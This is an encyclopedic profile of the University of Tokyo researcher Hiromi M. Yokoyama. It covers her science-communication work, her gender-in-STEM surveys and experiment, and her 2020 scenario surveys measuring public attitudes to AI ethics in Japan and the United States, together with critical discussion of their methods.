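# Hiromi M. Yokoyama: her career in science communication and her surveys of public attitudes toward AI ethics

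## From neutrino physics to the study of science and society

Hiromi M. Yokoyama is a professor at the University of Tokyo who studies how the public regards science and what scientists owe the public. She trained as a particle physicist and moved in 2004 to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. She spent about fifteen years studying disasters, research funding and trust in experts before artificial intelligence became one of her main subjects. From 2020 on, she and her colleagues developed questionnaires that measure which uses of AI people object to and why, and used them to survey people in Japan and abroad.

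### Career

Yokoyama recalls on her laboratory's website that she first hoped to be a science journalist, that experimental particle physics fascinated her, and that she took a doctorate on neutrinos under Koji Nakai before turning to STS. Her doctoral research was on the K2K experiment, in which physicists at KEK, Japan's accelerator laboratory, fired a beam of muon neutrinos (one of three known types of a very light, hard-to-detect particle) at the Super-Kamiokande detector 250 kilometres away and counted how many arrived. Fewer arrived than the beam should have delivered, which was evidence that some had changed type on the way. Neutrinos can do this only if they have mass. In *Kavli IPMUにおける人文社会科学研究*, her 2021 slides on humanities and social science at her institute, Yokoyama puts the collaboration at 150 people from ten countries.

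Yokoyama received her doctorate from Tokyo University of Science in September 2004. The next month she took a research post at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and Tokyo College's *横山 広美*, a University of Tokyo staff page, lists this as the point where she changed fields. In January 2005 she became a senior researcher at SOKENDAI, the Graduate University for Advanced Studies, where she joined a project on the history of very large scientific facilities, according to her entry, *横山 広美*, in KAKEN, the public record of Japanese research grants. The University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Science hired her as an associate professor in April 2007, and she won a science journalism prize the same year. Her first grant as project leader, in 2008, was for science communication, the exchange of information and views between scientists and the public, which she wanted to teach to researchers.

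She stayed ten years. In April 2017 she became a professor at the university's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies and at Kavli IPMU, its research institute for physics, mathematics and astronomy. She became deputy director of Kavli IPMU on 1 April 2022 (Kavli IPMU, 2022) and stepped down on 31 March 2025, according to the institute's *Yukari Ito and Mark Vagins appointed as new Deputy Directors* (2025). She remains a professor there.

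Two terms from her field recur throughout her work on AI. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises. The term comes from the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, which began funding research on such issues in 1990. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is the idea that researchers, companies, officials and the public should discuss a technology's effects while it is still being developed. A survey can help with both ELSI research and RRI because it lets people outside the laboratory raise objections early.

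### Who pays for science

Money is part of the reason a physics institute employs a social scientist. In her slides, Yokoyama divides the history of science since 1945 into periods, with the public replacing the government as the patron of science after the Cold War. Detectors and accelerators are expensive, take decades, and rarely yield anything a taxpayer can use. Her Kavli IPMU staff entry, *Hiromi Yokoyama*, lists her three main interests as the patronage of basic science, the policy and communication of very large projects, and gender in science. She took up the third in 2017 at the institute's request.

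In 2015, 2018 and 2019, Yokoyama and her colleagues surveyed public awareness of the International Linear Collider, a particle accelerator that physicists hoped to build in Japan with a very large public commitment. Each time, they asked roughly 420 people in each of four areas whether they knew of the project: Iwate, Tokyo, Osaka, and the neighbouring prefectures of Fukuoka and Saga. In all three years, more than half of respondents in three of the four areas had never heard of it.

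Crowdfunding reverses that relation, because the public has to know about a project before it can pay. In *Science created by crowds*, a 2018 case study, Ikkatai, McKay and Yokoyama compared crowdfunding with ordinary public funding. (Yuko Ikkatai became Yokoyama's most frequent co-author on the later surveys.) With public funding, other researchers act as gatekeepers twice, judging first the proposal and then the resulting article. STS scholars have long studied the second group, the "journal community" of editors, referees and authors who settle what counts as sound work in a field. Ikkatai and colleagues argue that in crowdfunding the backers take over the reviewing. They call these backers the Crowd Community and the outcome "crowd-supported science".

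Science crowdfunding raised small sums, far below the cost of a neutrino detector. By September 2017 the Japanese platform academist had funded 41 projects with about 57.7 million yen, according to *Science crowdfunding in Japan* by Ikkatai and Yokoyama. That is about 1.4 million yen per project. The older American site Experiment.com had funded 730 projects at about 10,000 dollars each. It is also unclear how far backers do the work of reviewers. In *クラウドファンディングは研究をひらくか*, a later analysis of academist, Saitoh found that backers' choices partly resemble peer review but may also rest on different criteria, and that researchers whose topics fit badly into ordinary grant schemes were among those who benefited. Crowdfunding success is therefore weak evidence of what a grant panel would have decided.

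The more lasting product of this work is probably Yokoyama's concept of a "Budget-funding Community", the people and institutions whose decisions about money shape a science, as distinct from those who shape it through decisions about publication. In her slides she applies it to large projects. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, drew up a master plan of such projects, and the education ministry drew up a roadmap. She argues that these became a budget community in their own right, one that anybody promoting a project must keep constantly in mind. She sets this beside a criticism of the European equivalent, that a place on the list matters so much that it encourages hype. The concept locates this pressure at the funding stage, well before there are results to exaggerate, but does not explain how to stop the hype.

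### Fukushima and "Group Voice"

Trust became an urgent matter after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 in north-east Japan led to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Several of Yokoyama's projects from the following years deal with the aftermath. The publication list in *Trust in Science* includes her study with Kazuya Nakayachi and Satoko Oki of how people's perception of hazards changed after the earthquake, and another with Saho Tateno on public anxiety about low-dose radiation and the role of mediators in explaining it. She also worked with Oki on a grant about how disaster scientists speak in public. The grant's keywords in KAKEN include the Italian criminal trial that followed the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, in which prosecutors charged scientists over their assessment of the risk.

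STS scholars use the term "deficit model" for the explanation that the public simply knows too little, and many of them dislike it. Yokoyama describes trust as a relationship among experts, institutions, media and society, not merely as a matter of poor public understanding. But she also summarises a 2018 paper of hers, on basic scientific knowledge and anxiety about hazards, as confirming the deficit model's influence in Japan.

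Her main practical proposal came from what she saw inside the university. In 2011 she worked on public communication for its School of Science, and she sat in on the first meeting of a group of nuclear physicists and earth scientists who had decided to measure radioactive material in soil and simulate its spread in the ocean. *緊急時の科学者による情報発信「グループ・ボイス」*, an essay she wrote five years after the disaster, describes how tense that meeting was and how unclear the rules were. Scientists normally publish a paper before they talk about their results, but the public needed these data before any paper existed, and nobody knew who would be responsible for the consequences of releasing them.

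Some in the Science Council of Japan called for "One Voice", the idea that in an emergency the scientific community should agree on a single view and announce it, to avoid confusion. Yokoyama thought this was unworkable because even on radiation alone, the relevant disciplines were too many and too varied to agree quickly, and a council that waited for agreement would never inform anyone. In 2012 she proposed "Group Voice" instead. She argued that researchers who already work together should speak as a group, because they can cover one another's gaps, and that there should be several such groups, because disagreement is normal in science and a single official view would suppress it.

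The 2012 proposal was chiefly an answer to One Voice, but the emphasis has since shifted slightly. The title of a 2021 magazine article on COVID-19 calls for Group Voice in place of "star scientists". Her website similarly says that information in a crisis should come from groups of experts who jointly ensure its quality, rather than depend on a single prominent scientist. Group Voice is thus an alternative to both enforced consensus and reliance on one celebrity, and the case against each is different.

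Several groups may contradict one another just when people need to know whether to leave their homes. At a Tokyo discussion reported in the RSA's *Science Communication after Fukushima* (2016), Shigeyuki Koide, who chaired Japan's association of science journalists, blamed the government's poor communication for the spread of multiple "scientific explanations", some of them unscientific. Takeshi Shimizu of the BBC contrasted this with Britain, where the chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, said publicly that foreigners had no urgent need to leave Japan. Beddington could give this advice on his own because he held a recognised office and was supported by a network of advisers in the ministries.

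COVID-19 made the objection more pressing, because experts spoke as a group and this did not settle who was accountable for what they said. *科学的助言とパブリックコミュニケーション* (Kano, Sumida and Sato 2021), a paper on scientific advice and public communication, describes something close to a trial of Group Voice, though it does not discuss the idea by name. From 24 February 2020 the government's panel of COVID-19 experts held press conferences without officials present and asked the public directly to change its behaviour. In April all twelve members and nine other specialists published advice online as volunteers. The government's own plan for epidemics called for uniform information through one central channel. Kano and colleagues write that experts and government were often out of step, and that people questioned whether the experts should be issuing such appeals and how far their responsibility extended.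 Panel members said in June that they had attracted both expectations and suspicions beyond their proper role.

Yokoyama's best evidence also comes from this history. On 15 April 2020 the epidemiologist Hiroshi Nishiura, who led the data analysis in a health ministry team, announced a worst-case estimate that without countermeasures 850,000 people would become severely ill and half of them would die. Kano and colleagues note that many people missed the worst-case assumption, that critics later attacked the number as excessive, and that not everyone in his team had supported the announcement. A group statement might have caught the problem. In *今，そしてこれから何が求められるか*, a reflection on the experience, Nishiura (2021) blames the immature relationship between science and politics in Japan, with experts straying into politics and politicians shifting responsibility onto experts. The British model did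 not do especially well in the pandemic either. Kano and colleagues observe that Britain and the United States, which had seemed well prepared, struggled to coordinate science and politics, while some countries that improvised did comparatively well.

Yokoyama had offered a partial answer on accountability in her essay. She wrote that scientists held back in 2011 because they feared political blame. She therefore suggested that a few representative groups, recommended by learned societies or the Science Council, could publish through government bodies while other researchers continued to release information as they saw fit. She added that the idea needed more work, and one difficulty with it appears in her later research.

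For *Support and trust in the government and COVID-19 experts during the pandemic*, Yokoyama and Ikkatai (2022) surveyed 1,420 people in May 2020 and a different 1,353 in February 2022. Respondents were recruited online from people registered with a survey company, and the samples matched the Japanese population on age, gender and region. The study drew on the theory of salient value similarity, which holds that people's trust in those managing a risk depends on whether they seem to share the values that matter to the issue, as well as on whether they seem competent and fair. The researchers used party support as a proxy for shared values.

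In both surveys, most supporters of the ruling parties backed the government's handling of the pandemic. Among opposition supporters, the most common answer changed from "I don't support it at all" to "I support it to some extent". Ruling-party supporters trusted the COVID-19 experts more, but trust in university researchers did not differ by party. Yokoyama and Ikkatai conclude that experts who advise the government have a harder time earning trust than ordinary scientists do. If they are right, a group that publishes through a ministry gains authority but may lose part of its audience.

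The trust finding seems better supported than their explanation for the change in government support, which they attribute to Fumio Kishida replacing Yoshihide Suga as prime minister in October 2021. Neither survey took place under Suga. The first was conducted under his predecessor, Shinzo Abe, and vaccines arrived between the two, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of Kishida replacing Suga.

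### Positions and influence

Yokoyama has had unusual access to the institutions she studies. In November 2014, according to KAKEN, she presented an education ministry committee with survey results on how to evaluate large scientific projects, in connection with the roadmap described above. She now sits on the graduate-school subdivision of the ministry's Central Council for Education, on a committee for strengthening universities and technical colleges in growth fields, and on the AI for Science Promotion Committee, which concerns the use of AI in research. She also lists board seats at the Toyota Foundation, the National Institute of Technology and the Japanese Society for Science and Technology Studies. These posts give her a chance to be heard, but they do not by themselves show that her surveys have changed any ministry's policy.

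In June 2022 Tokyo University of Science, where she trained, gave her its Tokyo Academy of Physics Award, which goes to former students and staff. Kavli IPMU's *Hiromi Yokoyama awarded the Tokyo Academy of Physics Award* (2022) lists the body of work the award recognised: the social responsibilities of researchers, ELSI, large projects and their local communities, gender, science communication and science policy.

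Abroad, her influence is mainly in science communication. She is on the editorial advisory board of the *Journal of Science Communication*, which has published several of her papers, and in 2024 she co-edited its special issue on trust in science in digital media. She is also a 2025–2029 committee member of the PCST Network, an international association for the public communication of science and technology. In her statement on the network's page *Hiromi Yokoyama*, she complains that the language barrier keeps much Japanese work from being noticed internationally, and suggests that social norms shaped by Confucianism and Buddhism could help science communicators build empathy without relying on direct appeals.

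## Surveys and an experiment on gender stereotypes in science

In 2017, Kavli IPMU asked Yokoyama to study why so few women in Japan choose physics, mathematics and engineering. Lack of ability is a poor explanation. Japanese boys and girls did about equally well in mathematics in TIMSS 2015, an international test of primary and junior high school pupils. Boys led by ten points in PISA 2018, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, but Japanese girls still came fifth in the world in the 2022 round, according to Shinnaga's (2026) opening slides for a Science Council of Japan forum, *STEM分野の未来を支える多様性*.

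Few of these girls go on to study the subject. *Effect of providing gender equality information on students’ motivations to choose STEM* (Ikkatai, Inoue and colleagues, 2021) cites figures from the education ministry's School Basic Survey. In 2019, women made up 27.9% of undergraduates in science departments and 15.4% in engineering. Their share was 38.8% in biology, but 19.1% in mathematics, 15.5% in physics and 5.9% in mechanical engineering. More recent figures give no sign of a large change. Tokyo Review's *Women's Universities and Japan's Gender Paradox* (2026) puts women at 27.9% of undergraduates in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The gap was wider at Yokoyama's university, where women made up 4% of physics students and 3% of mathematics students, according to her 2021 slides.

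Many Japanese high schools make pupils choose between a science stream and a humanities stream, and few switch afterwards. Interest in science falls before that choice. In a study of 630 junior high school pupils that Ikkatai and colleagues cite, boys and girls both rated their liking for science at 3.96 out of 5 at the start of the first year. By the third year, the boys' rating had dropped to 3.48 and the girls' to 2.89.

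Yokoyama led a project on the question from 2017 to 2021, with money from RISTEX, the part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) that funds research on technology and society. Her team consisted of Yuko Ikkatai, who later worked on the AI surveys, including one on awareness of diversity; Atsushi Inoue, who studies the economics of education; Azusa Minamizaki and Kei Kano, who work on science communication; and Euan McKay of the University of Tokyo. They hypothesized that the shortage was related to gender inequality in general, and that a strong "mathematics stereotype", the false belief that women are by nature worse at mathematics, was a cause of it.

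### Parents, the public and physics

The team mostly used SESRA-S, a Japanese psychological scale, to measure attitudes to equality. Respondents rate each of fifteen statements from 1 to 5. One statement, for example, is that women belong at home and men at work. Totals run from 15 to 75, and a higher total means a more egalitarian view.

In 2018 the team began by surveying 618 mothers and 618 fathers, each with at least one son and at least one daughter who had graduated from university. Parents with high SESRA-S scores did not mind which field girls chose. Those with low scores opposed girls choosing any field at university, according to Asia Research News' *Parental gender attitudes associated with Japanese girls’ reduced university participation*. The team had been looking for resistance to science, but these parents opposed higher education for girls in general, even though their own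 daughters had degrees. The sample probably understates this opposition because it excludes families where it kept every daughter from graduating. Most parents were fairly supportive of science, though. Parents favoured pharmacy most for girls, followed by information science, while civil and nuclear engineering ranked low.

Ikkatai, Minamizaki and colleagues surveyed 1,086 people aged 20 to 69 about 18 fields for their 2020 paper, *Gender-biased public perception of STEM fields*. Respondents rated nursing the most suitable for women and mechanical engineering the least. Physics ranked second-lowest and mathematics fourth-lowest.

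In a companion study, *Masculine public image of six scientific fields in Japan*, Ikkatai, Minamizaki and colleagues (2020) asked 210 people to write down three words for each of six fields. Answers included "Einstein" for physics and "welding" for mechanical engineering. Another 791 people then rated the fields and the words from masculine to feminine. They rated all six fields as masculine, mechanical engineering the most and biology the least. Women saw the fields as more masculine than men did, and people with less egalitarian views also tended to see them as more masculine.

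These images match the gender balance of the departments quite closely. People may call mechanical engineering masculine because nineteen in twenty of its students are men, but the image may also keep women away. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these two effects.

The team's study of entrance exams comes closer to measuring actual choices. Engineering and physics departments require physics in the exam, so a girl who drops it cannot enter either. In 2019 the researchers surveyed 1,101 science graduates and 490 professional physicists about their school years. Among the graduates, men and women who had liked physics in junior high school or the first year of high school were more likely to have taken it for the exam. Women were also more likely to have taken it if they had enjoyed museums and science magazines, or had thought early on that physics and mathematics mattered,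 according to Yokoyama's slides for the Science Council forum. The physicists, especially the women, held the mathematics stereotype less strongly than other science graduates did. The accounts of school years rely on memory, and people with long careers in physics may remember liking the subject at thirteen more than they did.

The evidence is mixed on whether the mathematics stereotype is linked to what girls study or plan to do. Inoue found that daughters of mothers who rejected the stereotype were more likely to study natural science, but found no such pattern for fathers. He and the team later analysed a 2012 survey of high school students and their mothers. They called it surprising that girls' interest in a scientific career was linked to their views on whether men should work and women stay at home, but had no statistically meaningful link to their own belief in the stereotype.

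### The social climate model

In 2019 the team tried to compare several explanations in a single survey, publishing the results in 2021. It started from a review by Sapna Cheryan and colleagues in the United States, who had grouped the reasons American women avoid computer science, engineering and physics into three factors. The first is a field's masculine culture, meaning stereotypes about the people in it and the talent it takes. The second is a lack of early experience of the subject, and the third is a gender gap in self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to succeed. Yokoyama's team added a fourth factor, social climate, meaning society's attitudes to women's roles and abilities.

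The researchers wrote a set of questions for each factor. For masculine culture, they asked, among other things, whether the jobs that follow a degree in the subject suit men, whether women have less mathematical ability, and whether people who enter such departments are clever. For social climate, they used the SESRA-S score, views on university education, and whether respondents agreed that women should be intellectual. They also asked whether respondents had heard that choosing certain departments makes a person less attractive to the opposite sex. They surveyed 1,177 people in Japan and 1,082 in England, all aged 20 to 69, and tested which answers were associated with seeing mathematics or physics as masculine.

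According to Kavli IPMU's Japanese release, all three of those masculine-culture items were linked to how masculine people in Japan considered both subjects. One social climate item was also linked, but only for mathematics. People who disagreed that women should be intellectual saw it as more masculine. In England, views on jobs and on women's mathematical ability were linked too, as was having heard the warning about attractiveness, but the attitude to intellectual women was not. Yokoyama concluded in Kavli IPMU's *Social context affects gendered views of STEM subjects in England and Japan* (2021) that no single remedy will work everywhere.

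The evidence for masculine culture is stronger than the evidence for social climate, because the same two beliefs turned up in both countries and for both subjects. Only one of the four social climate items reached significance in Japan, for one of the two subjects, and when researchers test this many items, a few will do so by chance. A respondent's own opinion of intellectual women also may not be a good measure of the climate around her. The English item comes closer, since it concerns what people have been told. Cheryan and colleagues' American model was meant to explain why women are absent from a field, while the model from Yokoyama's team explains how masculine the public thinks the field is, which is at most one cause of that absence.

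Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary found that countries with more gender equality tend to have a smaller share of women among their STEM students. This pattern, known as the gender equality paradox, is a problem for any explanation based on inequality. Yokoyama's 2021 slides list it as a remaining mystery. In 2026 she cited later work that attributes it to stronger mathematics stereotypes in rich, equal countries, and added that this does not seem to fit Japan. That looks right, though one exception does not disprove the general pattern. Japan is rich and has few women in STEM, but ranks 118th of 148 on the World Economic Forum's gender gap index, according to Tokyo Review.

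She has also begun to test an explanation that has little to do with prejudice, which is that pupils may choose by comparing their own marks across subjects. A girl who is good at mathematics but even better at Japanese would then go into the humanities. *Why are there so few Women in STEM in Japan?* (Yokoyama, 2025) describes preliminary work on about a million test results from third-year junior high school pupils. Girls outscored boys in mathematics, science and Japanese, but boys did better in mathematics and science relative to their Japanese marks. The provisional finding is that mathematics scores influence girls' choice of STEM, while science scores influence boys'.

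### The information experiment

It is hard to infer cause from any of these surveys, because a parent with egalitarian views probably also differs from other parents in education, income and much else, and any of those might explain why the daughter studies science. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured but not for the rest. Random assignment deals with both measured and unmeasured differences, because chance alone decides which treatment each participant gets. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the treatment.

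In March 2020 the team recruited 1,089 pairs, each made up of a first-year junior high school pupil and a parent, and randomly assigned each pair to one of four groups. The control group read a short text about social media, and a second group read one about careers in STEM. The other two groups read the careers text plus another, either on gender equality in Japanese society or on girls being good at mathematics. All participants answered the same questions before and after reading. The main question for pupils was whether they would think positively about studying mathematics, physics, engineering or information science at university, rated from 1 to 5. Parents rated their willingness to encourage this.

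The table gives the extra rise in each group compared with the control group, in points on that scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Texts read | Pupils' motivation | Parents' motivation to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.24) | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.21) |
| Careers and equality in society | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.29) | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Careers and girls' mathematics | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.35) | 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25) |

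Pupils started at about 3, so the best combination moved them by less than a quarter of a point. Ikkatai and colleagues conclude that information about equality, and about girls' mathematics in particular, is effective when added to the usual careers advice. The experiment shows that reading something about STEM raised pupils' motivation for a few minutes. It is less certain that the equality texts added anything, because the researchers compared each group with the control group and not with the careers-only group, and the intervals in the pupils' column overlap heavily.

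It is also unclear whether the texts worked by weakening the stereotype. Parents who read about girls and mathematics became less inclined to think women are worse at it, but the pupils' belief hardly changed. The pupils did become more inclined to think that mathematics would bring job opportunities.

The effect also did not differ between girls and boys. This reassured the team that such information does not put boys off. But if it encourages both equally, it produces more science students without much changing the proportion of women, which was the original problem.

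Ikkatai and colleagues also acknowledge that the exercise took only 10 to 15 minutes and that they did not follow the pupils to see what they chose at school. Many people evidently did not take in what they read. Only 23% of the pupils given the careers and society texts answered both yes-or-no quiz questions correctly, when guessing would have produced about 25%. By chance, the group that read about girls' mathematics included more egalitarian parents, so the researchers adjusted for this. They also adjusted for the quiz answers, which is questionable because the texts could have affected those answers, and adjusting for them can undo some of the benefit of randomising.

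### Quotas and women-only posts

The Japanese government recommended in 2022 that universities consider gender in admissions to some STEM departments, and more than 80 universities now reserve places for women, according to *Sexism, Meritocracy, and Attitudes toward the “Girls’ Quota” in Japan*, a 2026 conference abstract. In Times Higher Education's *‘Sharp rise’ in science gender quotas at Japanese universities*, Akiko Morozumi, a professor of higher education, said universities adopted quotas because scholarships and classes in high schools had not brought the results they expected.

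In *Can affirmative action overcome STEM gender inequality in Japan?* (2024), Yokoyama and the team express doubts about university admission quotas for women. They grant that quotas show girls, parents and teachers that universities are serious about recruiting women. But applicants under these schemes can sometimes get in without the advanced mathematics or physics that engineering departments normally require, and the team fears that people will conclude that women cannot manage these subjects. Classmates do not know who entered through a quota, so they could come to doubt every woman in the department. Quotas may also fail to attract applicants. Kanazawa Institute of Technology offered 40 places to women in 2008, received 12 applications, and soon dropped the quota. The team would prefer universities to address stereotypes and explain the job prospects. If universities do use quotas,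 the team wants them to support the students admitted, track their graduation rates and watch for stigma.

The argument follows from the 2021 model, in which doubts about women's mathematical ability are associated with a masculine image of the subject. If quotas strengthen those doubts, they reinforce one of the causes they are meant to counter. This is still a conjecture, and in her 2026 slides Yokoyama mentions a planned survey with the University of Chicago on whether quotas create the stereotype among science students. She also notes that admission by recommendation has increased the number of female students in South Korea and China.

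The same dispute has reached staff hiring. Times Higher Education's *DEI scepticism threatens to derail Japan’s gender equality push* describes the numerical targets that the government has set since 2006 for recruiting women researchers in natural science. Some universities meet these targets by advertising posts open only to women. Science Tokyo (2026) created seven such posts this academic year, and Tohoku University's *International Recruitment of Female Faculty Members* announces professorships in 11 departments and institutes. Both universities rely on an article of the equal employment law that permits special measures for women.

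In the summer of 2024 Yokoyama, Reiko Naka, Shawn Mobley and Jia Liu interviewed 20 science and engineering professors, mostly physicists and mathematicians at Japan's old imperial universities, about this practice. Yokoyama dates the resulting analysis to 2026. She identifies worries much like those about quotas, including that colleagues may rate all women lower, that departments may create a separate career track, and that women may want to hide how they got the job. She also accepts that the complaint of discrimination against men has some validity for the age group now applying. Twenty interviews can show what reasons professors give, but not how common those reasons are or whether women hired this way do worse.

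At the same forum, the law professor Mana Shimaoka argued for such measures. She said that treating everyone identically does not produce real equality where the disadvantage is structural, and that the gap persists if nobody intervenes. She cited company boards, where women hold 45.3% of seats in France and 41.5% in Norway, both of which have quotas, and 12.6% in Japan, which has none. Such measures may be easier to apply to boards than to physics departments, which need candidates with doctorates in a field where women are scarce from the first year of university.

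Researchers at Kyushu University found that women faculty at Japanese institutions tend to have either below-average or above-average research output. They attribute the low output to universities hiring young, less experienced women to improve their ratios, which is close to Yokoyama's worry. They attribute the high output to women having to outperform men to win the same recognition. This supports Shimaoka, because it means that ordinary recruitment is not neutral either.

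Yokoyama recommends abolishing women-only posts and opening every job to all genders, while removing bias from the selection. However, Zenbird reports that she praised Sony's plan to raise women to about 30% of its new technical recruits, on the grounds that a group of that size is no longer a minority. In her 2021 slides, she described her aim as equal opportunity, including equal access to support, rather than equal outcomes.

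For universities, she proposes what she calls the "Max Planck method", which she learned from the cosmologist Eiichiro Komatsu. The department itself approaches women until the long list includes enough of them, then keeps the same proportion of women on the shortlist, so that there are women among the finalists. This rule is a kind of quota, but it applies to who is considered and leaves the final choice open. The method also depends on there being women to approach, and the evidence that it works so far comes from Komatsu's experience rather than a comparison of departments that do and don't use it.

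## The 2020 scenario surveys on AI ethics and the people behind them

Yokoyama ran her first surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2020, during the gender project, and again used online panels. Governments and companies had already published many guidelines on AI ethics, but few researchers had measured how serious the public thought the problems were. The project's main aim was to score the ELSI of AI, according to its web page, the University of Tokyo's *Score EISI-Score ethical issues such as AI*. The team wanted scientists and engineers to understand people's objections while still developing a technology, according to Kavli IPMU and Kanazawa University's *AI 技術に対する社会の態度を「オクタゴン測定」で数値化* (2022). Three papers followed in 2022. Their data come from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared and before most people had used a chatbot.

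### The team

The same four people wrote all three papers. Ikkatai, who has published with Yokoyama since 2016, came from the gender team and soon moved to Kanazawa University. Tilman Hartwig was an assistant professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Physics of Intelligence, and Naohiro Takanashi worked in the university's Executive Management Program Office. *Artificial intelligence ELSI score for science and technology* (Hartwig, Ikkatai and colleagues, 2022) reports that all four designed the surveys and interpreted the results, and that Hartwig analysed the data. He and Ikkatai share equal credit as lead authors of that paper. Yokoyama's slides on AI governance, *AIのガバナンス 知っておきたい３つの論点*, present this work as data-driven social science.

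Arisa Ema, an STS researcher at the University of Tokyo who later joined the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, according to the Dutch think tank HCSS, had a much smaller part. Hartwig and colleagues thank her and Haruka Maeda for comments on the scenario design and cite her 2017 article on Japanese AI guidelines. She is not an author of any of the three papers, and the project page does not list her as a collaborator.

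The SECOM Science and Technology Foundation partly funded the ELSI score. It had made ELSI the theme of its research grants for fiscal 2019, according to its call for proposals, *平成 31 年度 特定領域研究助成 募集要領*.

### The four scenarios

The team used a scenario survey, in which people read a short description of one use of a technology and then rate it. The format derives from the Defining Issues Test, a 1970s test of moral judgement based on everyday dilemmas. Other researchers had already adapted that test for pharmacists and engineers.

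In each of the four scenarios, an information scientist describes a project:

- **A dead singer.** AI recreates the singer's voice and movements to perform new songs. The singer never gave permission, and the project may harm his or her reputation.
- **Shopping recommendations.** AI predicts what customers will like from their purchases and searches. Companies may steer them without their knowledge.
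- **Autonomous weapons.** Unmanned weapons keep soldiers out of danger and may kill more effectively. It is unclear whether AI should kill people and who is liable if it malfunctions.
- **Crime prediction.** AI uses card records and security cameras to predict theft and murder. The authorities could then restrict people who seem likely to offend.

The first scenario is based on a 2019 Japanese television programme in which a hologram of Misora Hibari, a famous singer who died in 1989, performed a new song in a voice reconstructed by AI.

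Every scenario then describes the technology, or something close to it, as already in use, and the scientist predicts that society will accept it. The last line is "May I continue on with this research?"

This ending probably makes people more lenient, because they have just read that the technology exists and will be welcome, and because the person asking for permission is a researcher who could lose a project. Since all four scenarios end the same way, comparisons between them are more reliable than the level of support for any one. The question is also about research, so someone who would let the scientist continue may still not want the police to use the result.

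Small differences in content also matter. Hartwig and colleagues cite a Japanese government survey in which 70% favoured using AI to spot signs of a possible crime from camera images and witness reports. The team's scenario adds restrictions on people who have not yet done anything, and the average Japanese answer was very slightly negative. The Japanese and English texts also differ slightly, although the team checked the translation by translating back and forth. In the scenario about the singer, the Japanese text refers to harm to *songen*, or dignity, where the English text has "reputation".

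### The ELSI score in Japan and the United States

The team adapted the ELSI score from a scale that marketing researchers had developed for business ethics. After reading each scenario, respondents said whether they agreed with the research and then rated it on 12 items, each from 1 (most favourable) to 7 (least favourable). Four items are ethical, such as whether the research is fair. Four are social, covering culture, tradition, religion and the public. Four are legal, covering whether the explanations to society and to individuals, the transparency, and the policies and laws are sufficient.

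The survey company collected answers from 1,108 people in Japan on 2–4 September 2020 and from 1,063 in the United States on 7–15 September. The table shows the averages for two of the questions.

| Scenario | Disagree with the research: Japan | Disagree with the research: US | Laws insufficient: Japan | Laws insufficient: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead singer | 4.08 | 4.17 | 4.46 | 4.01 |
| Shopping | 3.85 | 3.68 | 4.43 | 3.68 |
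| Weapons | 4.84 | 3.92 | 5.09 | 3.84 |
| Crime prediction | 4.10 | 4.31 | 4.68 | 4.09 |

Weapons were the most unpopular use in Japan but not in the United States, where people objected more to crime prediction and to the singer. Japanese respondents were more negative than American respondents on 50 of the 52 averages (13 questions for each of four scenarios). This is surprising given a Pew survey, cited by Hartwig and colleagues, in which 65% of people in Japan but only 44% in the United States said AI had mostly been good for society. People can evidently like AI in general but dislike particular uses of it.

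Hartwig and colleagues suggest that Japan's pacifist constitution may explain the gap on weapons. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also suggest that Japan's ageing population may make the country less receptive to new technology, but that cannot explain a gap between these two samples, whose average ages were 44.8 and 44.4.

They also write that none of the country differences is statistically significant. They compared each gap with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. That comparison shows that the two populations overlap a great deal. Whether the averages differ depends instead on the standard error, which measures how much an average would vary from one sample to the next. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, so with a thousand people it is small.

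On a scale from 1 to 7, the standard deviation is at most about 3, which occurs when half the people answer 1 and half answer 7. Even then, the standard error of the difference between these two samples would be about 0.13. The weapons gap of 0.92 is about seven times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The gap of 0.09 on the singer could easily be due to chance.

A habit of answering cautiously better explains some of the other gaps. Japanese respondents chose 4, the neutral answer, 36% of the time, and Americans 20%. When asked whether the shopping research makes sense, for example, Japanese respondents averaged 3.71 and Americans 2.97. Both averages are favourable, and a preference for 4 would by itself move the Japanese average towards neutral. This preference cannot explain the result for weapons, because the Japanese average there is above 4 and extra neutral answers would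 have lowered it.

No respondent was over 69, and the older respondents were generally more negative, so the surveys probably understate concern in the whole population, especially in Japan. Hartwig and colleagues recommend including older people in future. People who register for online surveys may also be more at ease with technology than others of their age. The Japanese sample under-represents big cities, because the totals for the country's eight regions are nearly equal. The paper describes this sample as matching the population by location, but its appendix lists 136 people from Hokkaido and only 66 from Tokyo, which has more than twice as many inhabitants.

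### Which traits predict an answer

The team used decision trees to find which traits best predict a person's attitude. A decision tree is a series of questions that splits people into smaller and smaller groups, meant to end with groups whose members mostly give the same answer. At every step the program picks the split that most reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of a group is favourable, its entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is 1 when the group is evenly divided and 0 when everyone agrees.

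Hartwig and colleagues illustrate this with the item on whether autonomous weapons are favourable from a public perspective. Of 892 people with clear views, 417 gave a favourable answer and 475 an unfavourable one, for an entropy of 0.997. The Japanese group gave 71 favourable and 282 unfavourable answers (entropy 0.724), and the American group gave 346 and 193 (0.941). The average of these two entropies, weighted by group size, is 0.855, so splitting by country reduces entropy by 0.997 − 0.855 = 0.142. The tree next divides the Americans by age. Of those aged 45 or under, 72% were favourable, compared with 54% of those over 45.

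The team measured each trait's importance in a tree by adding up its gains. They then combined the scores from 52 trees, one for each question in each scenario, giving more weight to the more accurate trees, and scaled the scores to add up to 100%. Country was the most important trait at 30.7%, followed by age at 29.5% and the score on a short quiz about AI at 18.0%. Occupation had 6.5%, education 1.1% and gender 0.7%.

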